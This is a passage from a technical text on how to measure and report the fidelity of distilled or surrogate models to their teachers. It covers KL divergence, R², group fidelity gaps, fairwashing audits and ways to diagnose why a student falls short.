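The absolute difference is easier to explain to a doctor, who can be told that the tree's risks are 5 percentage points away from the network's on average. The squared difference gives more weight to large gaps. One student might be off by 0.05 on every patient, while another is exact on 90% of patients and off by 0.5 on the rest. Both have a mean absolute difference of 0.05, but their mean squared differences are 0.0025 and 0.025, respectively.

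Neither measure shows the direction of the error. A student that overstates every risk by 5 points would lead a hospital to admit more patients, whereas errors in both directions might leave the number of admissions unchanged. The signed average of *q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ distinguishes the two cases.

The squared difference also has a meaning in terms of prediction. The Brier loss of a forecast *q* is (*q* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise. Suppose the teacher's probability *p* were the true one. The student's expected loss would then be

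*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Setting *q* = *p* gives the teacher's own expected loss, *p*(1 − *p*), which comes from the uncertainty of the outcome. The student's extra loss is therefore (*q* − *p*)². If the teacher gives a risk of 0.12 and the student 0.20, their expected losses are 0.1056 and 0.1120, a difference of 0.0064, or 0.08². Burger uses this result to justify squared difference as a measure of fidelity, but stresses that it treats the teacher's probability as a reference rather than the truth. If 20% of such patients really die, the student's expected loss is lower than the teacher's by the same 0.0064.

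The average KL divergence is

(1/*n*) Σᵢ Σₖ *p*ᵢₖ ln(*p*ᵢₖ/*q*ᵢₖ)

where *k* runs over the classes. It is the student's expected extra loss in the same sense, with the logarithmic loss −ln *q* in place of the Brier loss. It covers all the classes and is much more sensitive to differences between small risks. Moving from 0.500 to 0.519 and moving from 0.001 to 0.020 give the same squared difference, but the second has a KL divergence about 22 times as large (0.0162 against 0.0007). The order matters too. If the teacher gives 0.020 and the student 0.001, the divergence is 0.041, so understating a small risk costs more than overstating it.

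This sensitivity is a problem for decision trees because a leaf can store a probability of exactly 0 for a class that the teacher considers possible. The divergence is then infinite, and one such patient makes the average infinite. The builder can keep the leaf probabilities away from 0 and 1, or use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model's prediction with the average of the two and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. If the teacher predicts a risk of 0.12 and the student predicts 0, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.044.

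Goel and colleagues combine probabilities with a correction for chance. Their measure starts from Σₖ *p*ₖ*q*ₖ, the probability that two models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. They designed it to compare language models, and it does not suit a student meant to copy a teacher's uncertainty. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the sum is 0.52 for a perfect copy but 0.60 for a student that is certain of the first class.

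### R² and rank correlation

The formula for R² to the teacher is

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ)² / Σᵢ (*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)²

where *s*ᵢ and *t*ᵢ are now the student's and teacher's numerical outputs and *t̄* is the teacher's average. R² has no units, so it allows comparisons between a model of insurance claims and a model of house prices. It can also score a student on a small region. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), for example, calculates it on points generated around a single input.

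R² depends on how much the teacher's outputs vary in the test data. Suppose a student's typical error is 0.05. Among patients whose predicted risks have a standard deviation of 0.20, R² is 1 − 0.0025/0.04, or 0.94. In a narrower group with a standard deviation of 0.06, the same error gives an R² of 0.31. R² is negative if the student does worse than a constant equal to the teacher's average. A student can also have a high R² for probabilities but a lower one for log-odds, where differences between very small risks count for more.

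Correlation is not a substitute for R². The ordinary (Pearson) correlation ignores any constant shift or stretch. If the teacher's risks for three patients are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the student's are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the correlation is a perfect 1, while R² is −12.5. Spearman's rank correlation goes further and compares only the order of the outputs. Without ties, it is

*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σᵢ *d*ᵢ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

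where *d*ᵢ is the difference between input *i*'s rank under the teacher and its rank under the student.

In the largest insurance portfolio that Henckaerts and colleagues studied, a linear formula had an R² of 0.30 against the boosted model, but its Pearson and rank correlations with that model averaged 0.60. In another portfolio, a tree of depth four had an R² of 0.88 and the linear formula 0.62, yet their average correlations were almost the same, at 0.75 and 0.74. An R² of 0.88 requires a Pearson correlation of at least about 0.94, so the tree's rank correlation must have been below 0.6. This is probably because a tree of that depth has at most 16 outputs and cannot rank customers who share a leaf. The tree would set reasonable prices but would be poor at picking out the riskiest 1% of customers.

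Rank correlation is the right choice when people will use only the order of the student's scores. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) trains students to predict how uncertain a language model is about a question, so that users can identify answers likely to be false. It measures fidelity by the rank correlation between the student's and teacher's scores over 1,000 questions. The students with correlations near zero were also poor at detecting false answers.

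### Constant predictors and noisy teachers

A raw score is hard to judge without a reference. A skill score supplies one:

skill = 1 − *D*(student)/*D*(reference)

*D* is any measure of disagreement with the teacher, such as the mean squared difference. A skill of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative value means the student is worse than the reference. In one of Burger's tests, simple formulas that copied a network around chosen points had a mean squared difference of 0.0536, which is hard to interpret by itself. Their average skill relative to a constant prediction was 0.742, but near the chosen points it was only 0.258.

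R² and kappa are both skill scores. The reference for R² is the teacher's average output, and the reference for kappa is random answers at the student's own rates. The choice of reference can change which student scores best. Compared with a student that flags nobody, and so disagrees with the teacher on 5% of patients, the student that flags 50 patients has a skill of 1 − 0.04/0.05 = 0.2. The student that flags 100 has a skill of 0, although its kappa is the highest of the three. A reported skill score should therefore name its reference.

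A student's score may also be limited by the teacher's own inconsistency, since a language model that samples its answers may answer the same question differently each time. In *Staged Semantic Distillation*, Niu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to imitate language-model agents that trade in a simulated market. They ran the teacher 20 more times on each of 1,998 recorded decisions. When the teacher kept its original written analysis, a fresh run reproduced the recorded decision 93.7% of the time, averaged with equal weight on buying and selling. The student matched 91.0%, which is 97.1% of the teacher's own rate.

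That ratio overstates how closely the student follows the teacher, because a student that always gives the same answer would match 50%, which is 53.4% of the teacher's level. If we measure from 50% instead of zero, the student covers 94% of the distance to the teacher's level. When both had to produce a new analysis first, the ratio fell only to 92.3%, but the share of the distance covered fell to 79%.

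The ratio can also exceed 100%. If a teacher buys with probability 0.8 and sells with probability 0.2, two of its runs agree 68% of the time, while a student that always buys agrees with the teacher 80% of the time. Niu and colleagues therefore also compare the student's probabilities with how often the teacher gives each answer over repeated runs.

### Copying this teacher or merely being accurate

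The direct baseline, trained on the true outcomes, is a useful reference for fidelity as well as accuracy. If the baseline tree agrees with the network on 88% of patients and the distilled tree agrees with it on 89%, training on the network's labels made little difference to fidelity. A larger gap is harder to interpret, because distillation may have made the student more accurate, and more accurate models tend to agree more with any good teacher. Stanton and colleagues illustrate this with three independently trained models that are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%, even though neither the first nor the second was trained to copy the third.

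Correcting for accuracy does not fully solve the problem, because independently trained networks tend to make the same mistakes. In all three experiments that Geirhos and colleagues compared, image networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's errors were. A student could therefore share many of its teacher's errors simply because the examples were hard or mislabeled.

Stanton and colleagues add a control for this. They train a second teacher independently, distil a student from it by the same procedure, and score both students against the first teacher. The second student has never seen the first teacher's outputs, so its agreement comes from what similar teachers and their students have in common. The difference between the two scores measures what the first student learned specifically from its own teacher. If the first student agrees with the teacher on 92% of patients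 and the second on 91%, then 92% is weak evidence that the student describes this particular network. Stanton and colleagues often found differences that small.

The control requires training another teacher, which may be expensive, or impossible if the teacher is a commercial system whose training data are secret. The builder then has to rely on the direct baseline and on how often the student repeats the teacher's errors. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* adds a control that needs no second teacher, because it replaces the teacher with a random signal. In one set of its tests, students trained this way had the best accuracy, so a gain in accuracy after distillation does not prove that the student learned anything from the teacher.

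### Confidence intervals and repeated runs

A fidelity score measured on a sample of inputs has a margin of error. For agreement, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(*A*(1 − *A*)/*n*), where *A* is the agreement rate and *n* is the number of inputs. At 90% agreement, the margin is 1.9 percentage points with 1,000 test patients and 5.9 points with 100.

The bootstrap gives a confidence interval for any of the measures. The builder draws *n* test inputs at random with replacement, keeping the teacher's and student's outputs for each input together, and recalculates the score. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. To compare two students, the builder calculates the difference between their scores in each draw, so that both are scored on the same inputs.

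Kappa is much less certain than agreement when a class is rare. The student that flags 50 patients agrees with the teacher on 96% of patients, plus or minus 1.2 points. Its kappa is 0.58, with a wider interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.70, because kappa depends heavily on the few patients whom either model flags. Klein and colleagues found similar uncertainty in error consistency, with intervals still about 0.2 wide for 400 test images in their simulations. They also found that many published differences between vision models were not statistically significant.

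These calculations assume the test inputs are independent. If each patient contributes several records, the builder should draw whole patients instead of single records. Niu and colleagues drew groups of decisions that shared a date and a market index, which gave an interval of 95.8% to 98.4% around their 97.1%.

Such an interval covers one finished student, but another run of the same procedure may produce a different one. Niu and colleagues trained their student with five random seeds (the starting numbers for the random choices in training), and its accuracy over whole trading days ranged from 77.1% to 78.3%. Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted 500 students to fresh samples of 200 points each and plotted the spread of both the coefficients and the fidelity. Both spreads are worth reporting for a transparent student, since readers will interpret its coefficients or splits. A builder who wants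 to describe one teacher network should keep it fixed and vary only the student's data and seed, but should also retrain the teacher before claiming that the distillation method works in general.

### Choosing a measure for the purpose

*A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) sorts the measures into those that compare probabilities, those that compare decisions, and those that test whether the student's stated uncertainty is valid. Calibration, which belongs to the last group, requires, for example, that about 20% of patients with a predicted 20% risk of death actually die. A student can copy a badly calibrated teacher perfectly and still fail this test.

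| Purpose | Main measures | Also report | Compare with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the teacher | Accuracy and calibration on true outcomes | Agreement for each class, to show which decisions would change | The teacher and the direct baseline |
| Describe the teacher | Mean absolute or squared difference, KL divergence or R² to the teacher; kappa if the teacher returns only classes | Agreement where the teacher is wrong | A constant predictor and a student of an independent teacher |
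| Discover a pattern in the world | R² to the teacher together with accuracy on new outcomes | Whether students of independent teachers show the same pattern | The direct baseline |

Rank correlation can replace R² in any row if people will use only the order of the outputs. The independent teacher has opposite roles in the last two rows. For a description, the student should match its own teacher better than another teacher's student does. For a discovery, seeing the same pattern in both students is encouraging, because the pattern is then less likely to be an accident of one training run. None of these measures shows whether the student and teacher rely on the same features, which *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) measures separately.

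No single fidelity threshold suits every purpose. If the teacher flags 5% of people, a student that never flags anyone still agrees with it 95% of the time. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, notes that 5% disagreement may be low for a hard problem with many classes and high for an easy one with two. A threshold for R² would be just as arbitrary, because the same errors can give an R² of 0.94 in one group of patients and 0.31 in another where the teacher's outputs vary less.

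Some disagreements also matter more than others. A student that agrees with the network on 98% of patients decides differently for 20 of every 1,000. A hospital might accept this if the student admits those 20, but not if it sends them home. The hospital can set a limit before the test, for example that the student may send home at most one in 1,000 of the patients whom the network would admit. To support that limit with 95% confidence, the student would have to admit about 3,000 such patients without exception.

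## Where a good average score hides disagreement

A fidelity score is an average, so common inputs count for more than rare ones. If we divide the inputs into regions that do not overlap, the overall disagreement is

*D* = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*D*ⱼ

where *w*ⱼ is the share of inputs in region *j* and *D*ⱼ is the average disagreement there. Disagreement in a rare region can be large and still barely change *D*.

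Suppose the pneumonia network lowers the log-odds of death by 1.0 for patients with asthma, who make up 6% of all patients. A student matches the network exactly on everyone else but ignores asthma. The mean squared difference between their log-odds is 0.94 × 0 + 0.06 × 1.0² = 0.06. If the network's log-odds have a variance of 2.0, the student's R² is 1 − 0.06/2.0 = 0.97. Yet when the network predicts a 14% risk of death for an asthmatic patient, the student predicts 30%, and a doctor who inspects the student will conclude that the network doesn't use asthma at all. Effects of this size are plausible. Liu and Yang planted subgroup flaws of the same size in their stroke models, and these affected 6% to 13% of patients.

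By the same formula, a region with share *w* can have an average disagreement as high as *D*/*w*. With *D* = 0.06, a group of 1% of patients could have a mean squared difference of 6, or a typical gap of 2.45 in log-odds, enough to turn a 50% risk into a 92% risk. Likewise, with 98% agreement overall, student and teacher could disagree on every case in a group of 2%.

The formula works for agreement, absolute and squared differences, and KL divergence because they are all averages over inputs. It doesn't work for R², kappa or rank correlation, so a builder who wants to know where a low R² comes from should compare squared differences by region.

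### Disagreement near the decision

Disagreement often concentrates where the teacher is close to changing its answer. Burger measured this with a network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. He picked 50 locations where the network gave a probability between 0.49 and 0.51 and fitted a simple logistic formula around each, using randomly displaced copies of the location. He then scored each formula on new copies, grouped by their distance from the location.

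| Distance | Share of test points | Mean squared difference | Share of total disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 9% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 27% |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 64% |
| All | 100% | 0.0536 | 100% |

The formulas did about half as well near the locations they were meant to explain as they did overall. At those locations, their probabilities were off by 0.19 on average. Training on the network's probabilities instead of its classes made almost no difference (0.1093 near the locations). The overall figure is a correct average for the whole neighbourhood, but nearly four fifths of that neighbourhood is far from the location.

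*AtomEx* (2026) reports the same pattern for a more practical student, a scorecard with whole-number points that copies an image network's decision on whether a picture shows a certain class, such as a beagle. The scorecard's fidelity was 99%, but most of the test images had nothing to do with the class. Agreement was 99% to 100% on images that the network rejected by a wide margin and 51% to 80% on those it rejected narrowly, though there were only 18 narrow rejections.

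A student model can also get a high score when many of its acceptances are wrong. Of the images that the scorecard accepted as beagles, the network accepted only 61%. The network accepted 64 of the 4,158 test images. If the scorecard accepted all 64, it also accepted about 41 that the network rejected, which is only 1% of the network's rejections. Finding out how the network tells beagles from similar dogs requires a test set with many similar dogs.

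### Impossible and unusual test inputs

Synthetic inputs let a builder test regions where real data are scarce, but the resulting score may mostly reflect inputs that could never occur. In the census test mentioned earlier, Burger added noise to five numerical features in 250 people's records. About 73% of the altered records contained physically impossible values, whether or not the noise preserved the correlations between features.

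Most of the impossible values were negative capital gains or losses. Most people in the census have zero for both, and symmetric noise around zero is negative half the time, so for these people at least one of the two values is negative 75% of the time (1 − ½ × ½). Preserving correlations can't fix this, because the noise still extends below zero. Drawing whole records from the 150 most similar real people produced no impossible values.

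Preserving correlations between features does help avoid unusual combinations of values. In breast-cancer data, the average radius and perimeter of cell nuclei are almost perfectly correlated. Independent noise put 66.4% of the generated points where real cases are rare, compared with 11.7% for noise that preserved the correlation. For two weakly correlated features, both kinds of noise gave about 7%. A builder should therefore check separately for impossible values and unusual combinations.

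A third experiment showed that generated records can be almost all physically possible and still be unrealistic. LIME, a widely used program, explains a single prediction by fitting a linear formula to a model's outputs on altered copies of the input. Burger ran it on a random forest with six census features that did not include capital gains or losses. Only 0.2% of LIME's altered records were physically impossible, but a detector flagged 35.9% as unusual, compared with 10.1% of real records. On real people similar to the one being explained, the mean squared difference between formula and forest was 0.0172. When Burger fitted the formulas to nearby real records instead, the difference fell to 0.0064. LIME also sampled from a wider area, so unrealistic records may not be the only cause of its larger error.

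In the same experiment, the explanation could change even when the fidelity score barely moved. Independently shuffling the features of the nearby records left the mean squared difference between 0.0064 and 0.0066, but changed which feature had the largest coefficient in 16% to 20% of cases. Drawing a second sample alone changed it in 8%.

### Scoring on uniformly sampled inputs

Vidal and Ferry note that there are standards between matching the teacher on every possible input and matching it on a finite test set. One way to test the student more widely is to sample each feature uniformly over its whole range, which reaches branches of a tree that the test data do not. In the exact copy of the breast-cancer forest, for example, most leaves contain no patients. A test set of real patients cannot reveal a student's wrong answer in an empty leaf, but uniform sampling may.

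The drawback of uniform sampling is that it weights each region by its size instead of by how many patients fall in it. Suppose blood urea ranges from 0 to 60 in the data, and a student's tree has a branch for values above 40 that only 1% of patients reach. The student disagrees with the network on 30% of inputs in that branch and on 2% elsewhere. On real patients, agreement is 100% − (0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 2%), or 97.7%. On uniform inputs, a third of which have urea above 40, the same student's agreement is 88.7%.

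A low score on uniformly sampled inputs can therefore mean that the student disagrees with the teacher on rare but possible patients, or only on combinations of values that never occur. To find out which, the builder can delete the impossible rows and score the rest leaf by leaf. If the student is a tree, drawing a fixed number of valid inputs for every leaf, say 200, is more efficient than uniform sampling. The teacher can label these inputs, so each leaf gets its own score even if few patients reach it. The builder can report each score beside the number of real patients in that leaf.

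### Gaps between groups of people

The regions that matter most may be groups of people. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured whether students follow their teachers equally well for different groups. They trained neural networks and logistic regressions on four datasets, then copied each model into a generalised additive model and a small tree. One of their measures is the student's overall agreement with its teacher minus its agreement in the group where agreement is lowest. The table gives this gap in percentage points for students of neural networks.

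| Prediction | Groups | Additive student | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | Two sexes | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Income above $50,000 | Two sexes | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The gap is large only for the bar exam. Part of it may be noise. The roughly 2,000 students in the test set were spread over five groups, and the worst of several small groups tends to look bad partly by chance. But the gap was similar for both kinds of student model and varied little over five repetitions, so noise is unlikely to explain all of it. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always a minority.

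The size of a gap also depends on the measure. In the intensive-care data, the rate at which a tree agreed with the logistic regression it copied differed by only 1.2 points between men and women. But the AUC, which here measures how well the tree ranked patients the teacher predicted would die above the others, differed by 8.1 points. When a teacher rarely predicts death, a student can agree with it on nearly every patient while ranking the few predicted deaths badly.

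Balagopalan and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the fidelity gap between groups. Oversampling the smaller groups in the tree's training data had no consistent effect and sometimes widened the gap. Training the bar-exam network to treat the groups more equally cut the average difference between groups in the tree's agreement with the network from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the average difference in AUC rose from 5.8 to 7.0. In a simulation of law-school admissions, larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences between men and women in how often an admissions officer decided correctly. The assumptions about how people respond to explanations came from a different task, so the simulation shows a possible harm but not how large it would be.

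*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) looked for the causes of gaps in fidelity between groups by varying conditions in artificial data and measuring the fidelity of LIME's formulas. The gaps were much larger when a group's test data differed from its training data, or when the link between features and outcome changed for that group, than when the group was merely small or the model lacked a relevant feature. Collecting more records from the same source may therefore do little to improve fidelity for a group whose circumstances have changed.

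Distillation can also change how unequally a model treats groups, even if its overall accuracy stays about the same. *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) compared a teacher with its student on 2,000 census records. The difference between men and women in how often the model predicted a high income barely changed, from 0.180 in the teacher to 0.176 in the student, but a measure of how far error rates differ between racial groups rose from 0.431 to 0.490. The comparison included any group with at least 20 test records, so a few people could account for that rise.

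### Outside the data used for testing

Regional scores can predict how a student will do when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose a student agrees with the network on 98% of patients under 65 and on 85% of older ones. At a hospital where 20% of patients are older, overall agreement is 95.4%. At one where 70% are older, we would expect 88.9%. An average over the whole test set cannot give this forecast. The forecast can still be wrong if older patients at the second hospital differ from those at the first, and regional scores don't measure agreement on kinds of patients that neither region contains. Regions can differ sharply even within familiar data. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), the R² of a linear student was 0.289 for housing in low-income areas and about 0.65 elsewhere.

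In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simplified network still behaves like the original on new kinds of input. They simplified part of a trained network instead of training a student, but the same question applies to students. The networks were small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained to predict closing brackets in sequences such as "([]){}". There were 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep.

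To choose a closing bracket, such a network looks back at the right opening bracket by comparing lists of numbers attached to each position. Friedman and colleagues reduced these lists from 32 numbers to as few as four, keeping the combinations that varied most in the training data. The simplified network matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on bracket patterns that had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often disagreed with it, so anyone relying on the simplified version would have underestimated the original.

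Networks trained on this task tend to put almost all their attention on one earlier bracket, so Friedman and colleagues also tried a simplified version that used only the bracket with the highest score. It closely matched the original on familiar and new patterns. On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, though, the simplified version was this time slightly more accurate than the original, which was about 75% accurate. Matching the original on one kind of data outside the training set therefore doesn't guarantee matching it on another.

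In a larger experiment, Friedman and colleagues trained networks to predict the next character of Java code, then tested them on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified versions matched the originals less often on the new languages, especially when the next character belonged to a name that had appeared earlier in the program. Simplifying one component reduced agreement on such characters to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. Agreement did not drop noticeably on more deeply nested Java.

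One explanation is that the simplification keeps what varies most in the training data, and a feature that matters only for unusual inputs varies little there. A small tree similarly chooses the splits that remove the most disagreement on the transfer set, so it is likely to leave out the same kind of feature, although Friedman and colleagues did not test trees. Adding unusual inputs to the transfer set might help, but only for the kinds the builder thought of.

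Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, studied ordinary distillation into smaller neural networks on tasks that allow shortcuts, such as recognising a bird from its background. Students usually agreed with their teachers on familiar data but often diverged widely on test data where the shortcut fails. The smallest students, however, agreed with their teachers more on the unfamiliar data than on the familiar data, and their agreement fell as the teachers grew larger. Transparent students are smaller still, so a builder can't assume that fidelity will fall on new data, or by how much, without testing it.

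### Fairwashing

Someone who wants to mislead can choose where the student disagrees. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, describe a company that uses an unfair model and fears an audit. The company distils the model into a readable student that follows it closely but treats groups more equally, and shows the auditor the student. They call this fairwashing, and wrote a program, LaundryML, to show how easy it is. It searches for rule lists that minimise

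(1 − *β*) × disagreement + *β* × unfairness + *λ* × number of rules

Disagreement is the share of people on whom the rule list and the teacher differ. Unfairness is the difference between two groups in how often the model gives the favourable answer. Raising *β* produces rule lists that look fairer but disagree with the teacher more often.

On census data, where the teacher's unfairness was 0.13, LaundryML found a rule list with an unfairness of 0.058 that agreed with the teacher on 90.8% of people. An auditing tool that orders features by influence ranked sex second in the teacher and last in the rule list. The result for predicting reoffending was less convincing. Unfairness fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but agreement was only 74.8%, which should make an auditor suspicious. LaundryML also produced explanations for individuals. For every rejected woman it was tried on in the census data, it found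 a rule list that gave the same answer as the teacher and showed no unfairness among people similar to her.

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with more models, including neural networks, and with four definitions of unfairness. Logistic formulas with less than half the teacher's unfairness agreed with the teacher on more than 92% of people in census data, 96% in marketing data, 81% in reoffending data and 90% in credit data. The credit result means little because the teachers' unfairness there was already at most 0.04.

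Agreement allows this because it counts how many people the two models disagree on, and ignores who they are and in which direction the answers differ. Suppose a teacher approves 600 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women. A student rejects 50 of the approved men and approves 50 of the rejected women. It agrees with the teacher on 95% of men and 95% of women, yet the gap in approval rates falls from 20 points to 10. Balagopalan and colleagues prove the general rule. If *s* and *t* are 1 when student and teacher approve and 0 when they do not, then

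student's gap − teacher's gap = average of (*s* − *t*) among men − average of (*s* − *t*) among women

In the example, the right-hand side is −0.05 − 0.05 = −0.10. The gap can change by as much as the sum of the two groups' disagreement rates. A student that agrees with its teacher on 92% of each group could therefore show no gap even if the teacher has one of 16 points, the same gap in approval rates that the neural networks in the 2021 study had on census data.

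A builder can also produce the same effect by accident. A tree limited to a few splits may leave out sex even if the network uses it.

Testing a student on new people does not reliably reveal fairwashing. Aïvodji and colleagues found that most fairwashed students kept nearly the same fidelity and low unfairness on people they were not fitted to. Comparing the student with an updated teacher doesn't help much either. In one case, a formula made to fairwash a neural network agreed with that network on 95% of people and with three other kinds of model on 93% to 95%.

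The most direct check is to measure unfairness in the teacher's answers. This requires the ability to query the teacher, and *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) reports that recent work on auditing treats such access as the minimum for meaningful oversight. The auditor also has to choose the records, because a company can select a sample on which an unfair model looks fair. Real records are safer than synthetic ones. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes models that discriminate on real people's records but appear fair on the unrealistic inputs that explanation programs such as LIME generate.

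An auditor who has the teacher's answers can also compare them with the student's group by group. A large difference in agreement between groups may indicate fairwashing, but some difference is normal for any imperfect student, and the example above shows that fairwashing can occur even when agreement is equal across groups. The signed averages in the equation are more informative because they show exactly how much the student understates the gap.

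An auditor can also estimate how much room there was for manipulation by setting a minimum fidelity, such as 95%, and searching for the least and most unfair students that reach it. If all of them are about as unfair as the teacher, the fairness of the company's student is some evidence of the teacher's fairness. If they range from fair to very unfair, it is almost no evidence, because the company could have picked whichever student it liked. Aïvodji and colleagues found a wider range on the census data than on the reoffending data. This check can't prove that anyone cheated, and no known method detects every case.

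### What a fidelity report should state

*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) proposes that every distillation paper include a short statement of what the student is for, how it differs from its teacher, which differences nobody measured, and why the remaining ones are acceptable. Wang sets no universal limits, since an error that is harmless in one use may be dangerous in another. A low-risk student needs only a brief statement. Burger adds that the builder should choose the test population first, and report fidelity, invalid inputs and the stability of the explanation separately rather than as one score.

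For the pneumonia network, a report on a tree could look like this, with invented numbers.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose and teacher | Describes version 3 of the network to doctors and does not replace it |
| Test inputs | 2,000 patients from 2026, none of whose records helped train the network or the tree |
| Overall fidelity | R² of 0.93 in log-odds, with a 95% interval of 0.92 to 0.94 |
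| Fidelity near the decision | Average difference of 9 percentage points where the network's risk is close to the admission threshold, compared with 4 overall |
| Fidelity by group | For each sex, age band and major illness: number of patients, agreement, and average signed difference |
| Synthetic inputs | 200 valid inputs for each leaf; lowest agreement 71%, in a leaf that 3 real patients reached |
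| Other populations | Not tested at other hospitals |
| How the builder chose the tree | Highest fidelity among 40 trees on separate validation patients |
| Known differences | The tree ignores asthma, which lowers the network's risk estimates |

The entry on how the builder chose the tree matters because of fairwashing. A student picked from hundreds for its low unfairness needs more scrutiny than one picked only for its fidelity.

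The last entry should also include whether each difference is a fault. Wang points out that a student may differ from its teacher by design, to correct a mistake. Ignoring asthma would be such a correction if the tree were going to replace the network, but in a tree that is supposed to describe the network, it hides a dangerous error from the doctors who rely on that description.

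## Finding out why a student falls short of its teacher

A student can fall short of its teacher for three reasons. It may be too simple in form to express what the teacher computes, as when a tree with 16 leaves has to copy a network that gives every patient a different risk. The transfer set may contain too little information about the teacher, so that many different students fit it equally well and most of them differ from the teacher on other inputs. Or training may fail to find a good student even though one exists. Each cause needs a different remedy. A tree that is too small needs more leaves rather than more queries to the teacher, but adding leaves won't help much if the transfer set contains no very old patients with asthma.

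A student's errors may come from its teacher, which is worth checking first. In *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, Hara and Hino (2026) analysed simple networks in which the true rule contains a factor that the teacher lacks. They proved that strengthening this factor raises the student's error against the truth without changing its training or its error against the teacher. The distillation loss is therefore just as low when the teacher has missed something important. If a student has high fidelity but poor accuracy, the builder should improve the teacher or add true labels to the loss.

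### The order of the tests

The first test compares the student's fidelity on the transfer set with its fidelity on held-out inputs. If the student matches the teacher on the transfer set but not on held-out inputs, the likely cause is the transfer set. If it fails to match the teacher even on the transfer set, the cause is more likely the student's form or its training, because it doesn't fit the outputs it was trained on.

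The held-out inputs should come from the same source as the transfer set. If the transfer set is synthetic and the held-out inputs come from real patients, a third score, on fresh synthetic inputs, helps explain a gap between the first two. A drop from the transfer set to the fresh synthetic inputs means there were too few queries, and a further drop on real patients means the generated queries came from the wrong regions of the input space.

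The next step is to enlarge the student, because this needs no new queries. If fidelity rises on both sets, the smaller student was either too limited or badly trained. The rise alone doesn't show which, because a larger size can also overcome poor training. Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023), in *Expand-and-Cluster*, trained small networks to copy other small networks. Students the same size as the teacher could have copied it perfectly but got stuck at a high loss, while students four times as wide reliably came close to zero loss.

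The third step is to add queries to the transfer set. If the student has overfitted, its held-out fidelity should rise, and its fidelity on the transfer set will usually fall because a larger set is harder to fit. Once the two scores are nearly equal, more queries from the same source will do little to raise held-out fidelity.

The last step is to change the search while keeping the student's size and the transfer set fixed. The builder can try new random starting points, a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the student's parameters) or, for a tree, a program that finds the best tree of a given size. If fidelity on the transfer set rises, the old search had missed a better student of the same size.

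A stricter test of the search is to give it a teacher that the student can copy exactly. For a 16-leaf student tree, the teacher could be a random tree with 16 leaves. A perfect student then exists, so any shortfall on the transfer set comes from the search. The tree already fitted would be too easy a target because the same search has found it before.

### Stanton and colleagues' experiments

In 2021, Stanton and colleagues applied the same idea to image networks. They relied mainly on self-distillation, in which student and teacher have the same architecture. The student's architecture cannot cause a shortfall in this case, because a student with the teacher's weights would match the teacher exactly. The students learned only from the teacher's soft labels.

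Distillation worked as expected in an easy case, where the teacher was a small network trained on 200 handwritten digits. With enough extra images, up to several hundred thousand, an identical student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images.

The results were much worse on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with 56-layer ResNets, a common type of network. Adding synthetic images to the transfer set raised held-out agreement, but it stayed below 80%. The student also became less accurate. With few images it had been more accurate than its teacher, and copying the teacher more closely removed that advantage. When the teacher was a group of three networks, synthetic images raised fidelity and slightly raised accuracy.

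Stanton and colleagues then tried to find a better transfer set for a teacher made of five networks. Ordinary flips and crops of the training images gave 84.5% agreement on test images. The best alternative, blending pairs of images, gave 86%. Adding random noise or unrelated pictures made the students worse. Even 86% agreement is weak evidence that the student copied this particular teacher, because the independent-teacher control often scored almost as high. Deeper students gained only 2 to 3 percentage points.

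The students disagreed with their teachers even on the transfer set, the images the students were trained on. In self-distillation with 50,000 synthetic images, agreement on the transfer set was 95%. With a mixture of rotated, flipped and recoloured images, it was 60%. Yet students trained on that mixture agreed with the teacher on new images more often than some students that had fitted an easier transfer set better. Fidelity on the transfer set is therefore comparable only between students trained on the same set.

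To study the training problem alone, the researchers switched to self-distillation of a 20-layer ResNet. The student agreed with the teacher on 78.95% of the training data after 300 epochs (passes through the data) and on 83.3% after 5,000. The longer runs also dropped weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so the extra time may not explain the whole gain. Replacing the usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, with Adam lowered agreement.

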